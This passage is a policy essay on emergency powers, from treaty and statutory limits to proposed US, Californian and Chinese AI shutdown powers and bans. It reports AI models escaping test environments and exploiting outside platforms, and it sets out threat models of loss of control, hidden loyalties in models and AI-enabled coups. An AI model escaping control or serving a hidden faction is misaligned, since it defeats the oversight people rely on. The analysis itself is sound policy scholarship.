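Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, criticise this test in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They argue that fear creates a "mirage of consensus", because opponents keep quiet when criticism looks disloyal. They also think the test is too flexible. Chachko and Linos count the support of Bush, Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of Congress for rescuing the car industry as a consensus, even though the Senate had voted down a rescue. Schmidt and Kimbrell add that a time limit means little for a measure meant to bring about permanent change. In their view, legislation is already the proper way to show that enough people agree.

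Chachko and Linos reply that the second condition protects people against a consensus created by fear. They add that the test is meant only for stable democracies with strong courts, alongside existing legal limits. Their reply works when frightened people turn on a minority, but less well when they accept a measure that burdens everybody, such as recording all phone calls, because it may not discriminate against anyone.

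The test also replaces the proportionality test, which would be a serious loss in cases like the laboratory. All parties might agree to jail the owner, who may not belong to any vulnerable group, even though an inspection would be enough. Preventing an epidemic does not usually require transforming society, so there is seldom a reason to stop asking whether a milder measure would work.

### What Article 4 requires

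The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Siracusa Principles interpret, has its own rules for emergencies. Under Article 4, a government may suspend some of its obligations only if it meets these conditions:

- A public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the government has officially proclaimed it.
- The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
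- They are consistent with the country's other duties under international law.
- They do not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.
- They leave certain rights untouched. These include the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, and the bans on torture, slavery and punishment under laws passed after the act.
- The government immediately tells the other member states, through the UN secretary-general, which obligations it has suspended and why. It must also tell them when the suspension ends.

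Article 4 sets no maximum length for emergency measures, and a government must inform other states but doesn't need their consent. During COVID-19, many governments severely restricted rights without sending a notice, in some cases because they thought the treaty's ordinary limits on rights already allowed it. Article 4's conditions are most useful when a national court can apply similar ones, as the British judges did in 2004 under the European human rights convention.

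### Why Congress struggles to end emergencies

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. How well it works depends mainly on who can renew it and how easily. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency to last up to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60. Ackerman thinks this is too rigid, because a government still facing a real danger after 150 days would be tempted to ignore the law.

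The United States has the opposite problem. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a brief written notice. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without presenting the measure to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985, so the president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency.

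Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president with the support of 34 senators can continue an emergency that the other 66 want to end. Under the last step of Ackerman's system, 21 senators could end it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for his border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and was already planning to end it a month later.

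A majority can also avoid voting. The Act sets deadlines, in calendar days, for considering a resolution. In March 2025 the House decided that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for the emergency behind tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

Schmidt and Kimbrell support the REPUBLIC Act and the ARTICLE ONE Act, two bills that passed committees before the end of 2024 but did not become law. Both would end most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. The president would then need a majority in Congress to continue an emergency, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds to stop him. This change would probably matter more than any number of reporting requirements.

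### The tariff ruling

Courts can limit an emergency power even when Congress doesn't. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows the president to "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country, citing drug smuggling and trade deficits. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs.

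The court decided what the president could do in an emergency, but not whether there was one. The first question is easier for judges, who know more about the meaning of a law than about drug smuggling. But ruling only on that question leaves a president free to declare a doubtful emergency and use whatever powers the law does grant. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants courts to review the facts as well, without deferring to the president. One of its examples is Trump's claim that illegal migration amounts to an "invasion".

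On the day of the ruling, Trump announced new tariffs under a different law. That law caps them at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so he could not continue them by signing a notice each year.

### Canada's nine-day emergency

In early 2022 hundreds of lorries blocked the centre of Ottawa in a protest against COVID-19 rules, while other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned some gatherings and ordered banks to freeze certain people's accounts. It ended the emergency nine days later.

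The Act has several of the safeguards that Ackerman and others recommend. In Quan's *Q&A with Professor Nomi Claire Lazar* (2023), Lazar, a political theorist, praises it for letting the government act first but making it face a debate almost immediately. Ministers must present a declaration on Parliament's first sitting day and defend it the next, and Parliament can cancel it. Lazar contrasts this with Alberta's provincial law, which lets ministers declare an emergency whenever they think one may exist. They don't have to give reasons, and 28 days can pass before legislators have to approve the declaration.

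The federal Act also requires an inquiry after every emergency. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, held public hearings and questioned the prime minister. In February 2023 he reluctantly concluded that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, though he said reasonable people could disagree.

The threshold depends on a definition taken from the law that governs CSIS, Canada's security intelligence service. The relevant part covers "serious violence against persons or property" for a political purpose. According to Advocates for the Rule of Law, a Canadian legal group, the director of CSIS told Rouleau that the service had not found that the protests met the definition, but that he had still advised the prime minister to use the Act. The government argued that ministers could consider more information than CSIS and interpret the words more broadly. It refused to publish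 its legal advice. The group answers that ministers may reach a different conclusion from different facts, but can't apply a looser definition.

The courts took the stricter view, beginning with Federal Court judge Richard Mosley, who ruled against the government in January 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in *2026 FCA 6* (2026) that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. Economic damage from the blockades was not enough to meet the definition, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al*. The measures also violated two constitutional rights, because the ban on gatherings criminalised even peaceful protesters and banks had to hand over financial information without a warrant or clear procedures.

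Rouleau and the courts therefore disagreed mainly about how much room the law left for ministers' judgement. According to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The complaint has some basis, since Mosley admitted he might have supported the decision if he had been at the cabinet table. Lazar agrees that reviewers should judge leaders by what they knew at the time. But she thinks the risk of judging a leader unfairly matters less than the risk of giving leaders vast power without accountability.

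The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). The parties and others have until May 2027 to file their arguments, and there is no hearing date yet. The final ruling on a nine-day emergency will therefore come more than five years after it ended. That may be soon enough to guide the next government, but it is far too late for someone who could not pay the rent from a frozen account, so people directly affected by an order need access to a judge within days.

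### Secrecy

The police need to keep the search secret until they arrive, and they may have to protect the former employee from revenge. But an official who wants to search a critic's business would ask for the same secrecy, and outsiders couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Having a judge review the evidence in private gives some protection, but it is weak if the judge hears only from the government. From 2006, a secret American court approved the mass collection of phone records without hearing any opposing argument. After the programme became public, an ordinary appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it. Congress then allowed the secret court to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy in important cases.

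Britain and Canada use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who can see secret evidence and challenge it on a suspect's behalf. They generally can't discuss that evidence with the suspect, who may be the only person able to explain it. In the laboratory case, an advocate could ask why the former employee left and whether anyone else has seen the hidden rooms. Those questions would expose some false alarms, but not a lie that only the owner could recognise.

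Most secrets also lose their value over time. Ackerman notes that news of a police operation is of little use to terrorists a week later. Officials can publish the plan for the search soon after it ends, though the informant's name may need protection for years. Instructions for making a weapon should stay secret permanently, but officials can remove them from a document and publish the rest. The legal rule should never be secret. If ministers think a law allows them to search on a 4% suspicion, they can say so without revealing whom they suspect.

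Publication rules depend on the people who enforce them. Ethiopia's constitution requires an independent board to publish, within a month, the names of everyone arrested under a state of emergency and the reasons for their arrest. Ackerman admires the idea but has doubts about the country's democracy. Ethiopian governments have since detained thousands of people in emergencies.

### An order for the laboratory

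Here is a possible order for the sealed inspection. The dates and sums are invented, and the police know only about the hidden rooms.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Target | The company's laboratory at one address. The order covers no other building and nobody's home. |
| Evidence | A former employee reports a weapons project. The police have confirmed that the company leaves several rooms out of its safety records. If one flagged laboratory in 1,000 is a weapons project, the probability here is 4.3%. The company may instead be hiding a valuable vaccine process. |
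| Permitted acts | Police may seal the building. Independent inspectors may enter every room, take samples and copy safety and purchase records. Nobody may detain the staff, destroy samples or search personal messages. |
| Expiry | The police must enter by 8 March. The order ends 72 hours after they enter. |
| Judge | Judge A signs after hearing a special advocate for the owner. Judge B, who has no part in the first decision, hears any complaint within 24 hours of entry. |
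| Publication | The owner receives a copy on entry, without the informant's name. The court publishes the order and the results on 1 April. A judge may delay particular passages for up to six months at a time, with written reasons. |
| Compensation | If inspectors find no weapons project, the police pay $10,000 a day plus proven losses within 30 days. The company need not show that anyone was at fault. A judge may reduce the payment if inspectors find dangerous negligence. |

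If the police see someone about to remove a weapon, they should be able to enter without a judge's approval, then seek it within 12 hours. Lazar recommends the same order for legislatures, with the decision first and the debate afterwards. If the judge finds that the police had no good reason to hurry, they should leave and pay compensation.

A second inspection should require new evidence or a new method. Suppose again that inspectors would find proof in nine out of ten real weapons projects. If they find nothing, the probability that a project exists falls from 4.3% to about 0.45%. Officials could still use the formula to justify returning, because 0.45% is above the original threshold of 0.075%. But an identical search would probably miss a weapon that the first one missed. At 0.45%, another search with the same costs is worthwhile only if it would avert at least 13% of the expected loss.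 Lawmakers could borrow from Ackerman and require one judge to approve the first inspection, two to approve a second, and three to approve any further inspection.

A country that could afford the inspections could easily afford to compensate every innocent laboratory. If the police inspected all 2,088 laboratories with hidden rooms and paid the 1,998 innocent ones an average of $50,000, the total would be about $100 million. On the earlier figures, the inspections would save an expected 72,000 lives, so compensation would come to about $1,400 per life saved.

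Ackerman would take such payments from the security agency's own budget, to give it a reason to release innocent people quickly. He complains that governments have often paid late and very little. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned. At 5% interest, that was equivalent to paying $3.36 at the time for each day of a two-year detention. But if the agency has to pay all the compensation and gains nothing from the lives it saves, it may avoid inspections it should make. The legislature could give the agency enough money each year to cover the false alarms expected from careful work, and take any further payments from the rest of the agency's budget.

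The rule creates another bad incentive, because an agency that must pay innocent people may look for something to charge them with. Ackerman therefore proposes that the government pay people for their first weeks of emergency detention even if prosecutors later charge them, and recover the money only if a court convicts them of terrorism. In the laboratory case, the police should likewise have to pay unless they find a weapon or serious danger, whatever else turns up in the files. They should also need a judge's permission to use those files to prosecute an unrelated crime. The judge should consider what the person did, not just the maximum sentence. A rule that allowed prosecution for any crime with a long maximum sentence would not have protected the artist Steve Kurtz, because the fraud charges against him met that test.

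## Emergency powers and bans proposed for advanced AI

In the second half of 2026, American politicians proposed powers over advanced AI that ranged from temporary orders to a permanent ban on whole classes of systems. The temporary orders resemble the one for the laboratory, which covers one building, rests on stated evidence and expires after 72 hours. The sponsors fear that someone could use a very capable model to make a weapon or attack a power grid, or that a model could act against its developers' wishes in a way they can't stop. The second threat is usually inadvertent, like a leak from a badly run vaccine laboratory, because the developers don't want it to happen.

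Several proposals mention superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Others mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human help. Supporters of these proposals worry that self-improvement could produce superintelligence before governments have time to react.

### Why the sponsors want to act now

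In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped during a cyber incident. Within days, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

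Other politicians cite more incidents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that binding federal standards were needed because of the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, adds that Congress failed when it let technology companies regulate themselves on social media.

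When a model breaks out of a test and into another company's computers without authorisation, that is a warning, because a more capable model that did the same might be much harder to stop. Aum Shinrikyo's harmless early attacks were a similar warning. But a count of incidents doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. If companies ran ten times as many AI agents as the year before, and each agent was half as likely to misbehave, there would still be five times as many incidents. Several incidents may also share one cause, such as a flaw in how one company trains its models, so they may not be independent signs of danger.

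Supporters also point to the speed of progress. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen describes a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, though many real tasks are not well specified, and progress on those may be slower.

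Fast progress weakens the case for waiting. If the doubled rate continued, models would improve as much in 18 months as they would have in three years at the earlier rate. A law based on 2026 models could be out of date before it took effect.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping bill, S. 5493, in September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and require companies to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and review procedures in place. The agency would also supervise the destruction of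 any superintelligence.

Anyone who broke or evaded these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means dissolving the company.

The ban depends on what a system can do, so prosecutors would not need evidence that a developer was planning something dangerous. The bill covers superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and Schlangen quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, even inside a company.

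Schlangen mainly objects that this would outlaw systems already in use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said today's models could automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. The definition of superintelligence may have the same problem, since it includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios notes that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president thought might count as artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most mental work).

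Under the bill's ban on possession, nearly every leading developer would be breaking the law from the first day, and officials could choose which ones to prosecute. The chemical weapons law in the *Bond* case gave prosecutors similar freedom. A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to stop the leading companies, so it should cover their current systems. That aim would justify a pause on new development, but a ban on possession goes much further.

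Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A researcher might therefore face prison for training a model that turned out to be better at AI research than expected, if a jury thought the researcher knew this could happen.

Congress could narrow the bill by banning a process instead of a trait. For example, it could forbid companies to let AI systems design and train their successors unless people review each major step. Casar has suggested something closer to this, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that might attract Republican votes. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

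Sanders accepts that the fears may turn out to be wrong, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Sunstein's objection to strong precautionary principles applies here, because a ban has dangers too. It could delay medicines and software repairs, and a country that ignored it might take the lead. A small chance of a disaster that killed billions could outweigh all these dangers, but supporters still need to estimate them and compare them with those of a narrower ban.

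### Emergency orders in Congress

Other bills would let officials stop a particular model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026) describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of such a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

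This version defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Independent examiners who thought a model posed an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

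The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last up to 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

This is close to the order for the laboratory, and it has most of the safeguards that Ackerman and others recommend. But no judge approves the order first, and the Secretary could keep making fresh findings every 90 days without needing a larger majority in Congress. The definition also sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so one Secretary might accept 0.1% and another might require 10%.

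Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill with similar limits in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics complain the bill would let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. As described, though, the figure of 50 in the July FRONTIER Act is the amount of harm officials must foresee before they can act, so they could act before anyone died. Any threshold for emergency action has to leave smaller dangers to ordinary law.

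A more serious difficulty is that the emergency powers cover only imminent threats, and officials may have no other way to act. Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company's draft would also effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. This protects developers from a president who wants to use an unrelated emergency law. But if the definition of an imminent risk leaves out a real danger, such as a half-trained model that will become dangerous in six months, officials may have to wait until the last moment.

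Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the new version with two other bills. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest and is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

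The three representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

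The SAFE AI draft would let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Officials might therefore have the harshest power long before they had inspectors who could tell them when to use it. Congress could reduce this problem by sending evaluators into the few largest companies first.

### California's shutdown proposal

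California published its own recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to follow state standards and undergo independent testing throughout a model's development. Four outside experts and the state's emergency office advised on the recommendations. The legislature would have to turn them into law, so it could decide what counts as an emergency, who signs the shutdown order and when the order lapses.

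| Proposal | What triggers it | What it permits | Who decides | When it ends | A likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a single precursor trait | A ban, a pause on advanced development, and prison | A new agency, prosecutors and courts | The pause ends when the agency and its rules are ready; the ban is permanent | Prosecuting only companies the government dislikes |
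| FRONTIER Act, July version | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspending or restricting one model | Commerce Secretary, then a hearing and courts | After 45 or 90 days, unless renewed | Renewing an order again and again on weak findings |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger, or failure to meet standards | Halting a model, blocking its release, limiting the growth of capabilities | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | The sponsors' announcement gives no end date | Approving a friendly company's model sooner than a rival's |
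| California's recommendations | An emergency, or self-improvement beyond a cap | Immediate shutdown | The state | For the legislature to set | Stretching "emergency" to cover a political dispute |

### Declaring an emergency before there is one

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns against governments invoking emergency powers over AI before there is an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders took a step towards this in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. The speech changed no law, because only a president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). His bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee in September, and he plans to bring it back when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

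A president's declaration of a national emergency over advanced AI would open up special powers that Congress wrote for other crises, and Congress would find the emergency as hard to end as others. It would also be hard to tell when the danger had passed, since officials could cite each new model as a reason to continue.

However, supporters of early action have good reason to fear that an AI disaster would leave no time to write a law. Congress can deal with this by creating an emergency power now that officials can use only when a defined trigger occurs. The FRONTIER and SAFE bills both take this approach. It addresses much of Frazier's concern if the trigger is a particular event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, but much less if the trigger is only that models are getting more capable, because that will be true every month.

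The proposed ban would be enacted through ordinary legislation rather than by declaration, so both houses would have to debate and pass it in public. That makes it more legitimate than a president's order, but also means a mistake in its definitions could last for decades.

### How AI differs from a pathogen laboratory

Some politicians want to regulate AI as governments already regulate dangerous germs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and the levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Graded levels are a sensible way to match measures to the danger, but AI differs from germs in several ways that affect which measures make sense.

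An AI model can have far more users than a stored pathogen, which is useful to only a few researchers. The same model may help a hospital write records, a student learn chemistry and a company fix its software, and a sudden shutdown could harm all of them. Suppose a dangerous model would kill 10,000 people on average and a shutdown order would avert half of those deaths. If ending public access does harm equivalent to 50 lives, the order is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 50 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1%. If the company has not released the model and the order does harm equivalent to half a life, this threshold falls to 0.01%. The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that officials should be much readier to pause unreleased models than to shut down ones that many people rely on.

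Officials can also seal a laboratory and know where its germs are, but an AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. A shutdown order to the developer does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded or stolen. This is another reason to act before release, and to doubt that an emergency order could always stop a model later.

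Experts also disagree far more about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Most people will accept that a threat is real if inspectors find a weapon in a laboratory, but two researchers can watch the same AI model escape from a test and disagree about whether its successors could kill anyone. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Many gave much lower or higher figures.

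Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction by AI, because there are no closely similar past cases and no well-tested theory from which to derive it. The estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that officials shouldn't treat 5% as a measurement. But a decision to do nothing also depends on a judgement that the probability is low enough, so officials can't avoid the problem by ignoring the estimates.

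Policymakers can choose measures that make sense across most of the disputed range of probabilities for a catastrophe. Reporting incidents and letting outsiders test models would be worthwhile even if a catastrophe were quite unlikely, because they cost little and would improve the estimates. A permanent ban with prison sentences makes sense only if the probability is much higher or the potential loss is so large that even a tiny probability justifies it.

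### The power that control of AI gives a government

Government control of the most advanced AI could greatly help a president stay in office, whereas seizing germs from a laboratory would not. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have always needed other people to fight, run offices and collect taxes. Those people can refuse or hesitate to take part, as some South Korean soldiers hesitated in December 2024. AI systems that did the same work might not refuse, and a leader who controlled them would need far fewer supporters.

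The three researchers describe several ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that obeyed only that person. Someone could secretly train a model to appear neutral while serving a particular person or group, and other organisations might then build their own systems with it. A few people might have sole access to AI that was unusually good at planning, persuasion or hacking, and could use it to prepare a takeover with capabilities nobody else could match.

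An emergency power could help such a group if officials could use it selectively. A president could halt every leading model except an ally's, leaving that ally without equals. The evaluators inside AI companies could learn how to copy or secretly alter the models they were testing. Nationalisation would concentrate control even more. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that this earlier Senate bill leaves open even nationalisation as a way of "preventing or managing" superintelligence.

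Leaving the companies alone is dangerous in the same way. *AI-Enabled Coups* also considers company executives who might seize power, and without outside inspectors a hidden loyalty might go unnoticed. The risk that a government will misuse a power should therefore be compared with the risk of leaving the same capability in private hands.

By the earlier test for catastrophic misuse, *p* × *e* must exceed *q*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *e* is the share of that risk a control regime would avert, and *q* is the added chance of an equally harmful dictatorship. If AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the regime would avert 30% of that risk, the regime is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a dictatorship by less than 1.5 percentage points. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, the limit is 0.15 points. People who disagree about the danger from AI will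 therefore disagree about how much power it is safe to give the government.

Legislators can reduce *q* without giving up the power to stop a model. An order could allow officials to halt a system but never to run it, copy it or change its goals. The same technical standard could apply to every developer, including government laboratories and the armed forces. Several evaluators who answer to different bodies could check the same model for hidden loyalties. The most worrying provision in a shutdown law would be an exemption for the government's own AI, because the executive could keep running its systems after shutting down everyone else's.

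### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. People would have time to notice problems and respond. On this view, keeping the most advanced models in a few hands would be a mistake because it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed.

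One argument against relying on restriction is that small risks of a leak at many organisations add up to a large one. Suppose 20 organisations have a dangerous model and each has a 3% chance per year of losing a copy. The chance that at least one copy gets out in a year is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Protection that depends entirely on secrecy would then probably fail within two years. Better software security and early detection of epidemics would still help after a leak.

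They also doubt that developers can make a model refuse every harmful request. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information showing that the email is part of a fraud. An email service can scan for the fraud later, whichever model wrote the message. This argument works well for common crimes, where defenders see many attempts and can improve between them. It is weaker for a weapon that could cause an epidemic, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

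Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants to speed up defensive technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, secure software and widely available tests for disease. But in a January 2025 essay, he suggested that if liability rules proved too weak, governments could prepare a way to reduce the world's computing power for AI by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

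His design is unusual because it tries to prevent selective use. Each large AI computer would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down a rival's computers without shutting down all the others. A pause would therefore be very disruptive, which should discourage officials from using it for minor purposes, but it would punish careful developers along with reckless ones.

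Whether resilience can replace coercion depends mainly on what kind of disaster AI might cause. Defences against criminals with somewhat better tools can reduce the harm so much that harsh measures are no longer justified, but resilience would prevent very little of the harm from a system that can find a way around every defence people build. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a system too speculative to justify drastic measures, while supporters of a ban think it is the main danger to prevent. Both sides could still support defences against epidemics and cyberattacks, since these would save lives in either case.

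### China's emergency planning

China has placed AI within its existing system for handling disasters. In 2025 its leaders issued a revised national emergency response plan that lists AI security with epidemics and cyberattacks among the risks officials must prepare for. That April Xi Jinping also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The advantage is that officials who already deal with other disasters have to think about AI before an AI disaster happens. They may also know whom to call in another country if an AI accident crosses borders.

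The Chinese system has much weaker protection against misuse than the American proposals. The Communist Party controls both the officials who would declare an emergency and the courts that might review it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and China's rules already require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Officials could therefore treat a chatbot that criticised the government as a security problem and use the same powers against it as against a model that helped someone attack a power grid.

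### Treaties and sabotage

A national ban can't stop a laboratory abroad. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted a possible treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones. That limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's proposed threshold.

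Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than a small biological laboratory. Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries would therefore register the chips, keep larger groups of them in monitored buildings and accept checks on their use. They would also forbid research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing power. This ban would be harder and more intrusive to enforce, because a new idea may exist only in a researcher's notes. MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

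The draft would also let members take protective action if there were credible evidence that someone was about to create superintelligence. This could include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI facilities, even in a country that had not joined. The stated justification is the right of self-defence.

International law gives only limited support to using force against countries outside an AI treaty. A treaty can't bind a country that hasn't joined it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties, so members couldn't give themselves a new right to attack outsiders. They would need authorisation from the Security Council, or would have to face an attack imminent enough to justify self-defence, and training a model is not in itself an armed attack. Members can consent to inspections and to the removal of illegal chips from their own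 territory, which is a much sounder basis for enforcement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that states would threaten each other's AI projects without a treaty, a situation it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country seemed about to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals could escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training, attacking its power supply and finally bombing its data centres. Knowing this, each country might hold back. The paper recommends making this threat more stable by agreeing which actions would trigger which responses and by building data centres far from cities.

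The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate after an attack. But sabotage of an AI project would come before any attack, so it would be preventive force, which a false alarm could trigger. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether the computers inside are designing medicines or training a dangerous model. A government that feared sabotage might also hide its work, as Iraq did after Osirak, and refuse inspections that could have reassured its rivals.

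Sabotage through computers can be unlawful. Many lawyers would treat a cyber operation as a use of force if it destroyed equipment or killed people as a bomb would, and milder interference can still violate another state's sovereignty. A state may take some otherwise unlawful steps, called countermeasures, to make another state stop breaking the law, but these must be proportionate and must not involve force. If no treaty forbids a country from training a powerful model, its rivals may have no breach to respond to. This is a strong reason to negotiate limits first, since they would give governments a lawful way to object, demand inspection and apply pressure before anyone considered an attack.

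Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was writing about governments acting under an international agreement and has rejected violence by individuals, though some readers thought he was endorsing violence in general. MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* also reserve the use of force for states.

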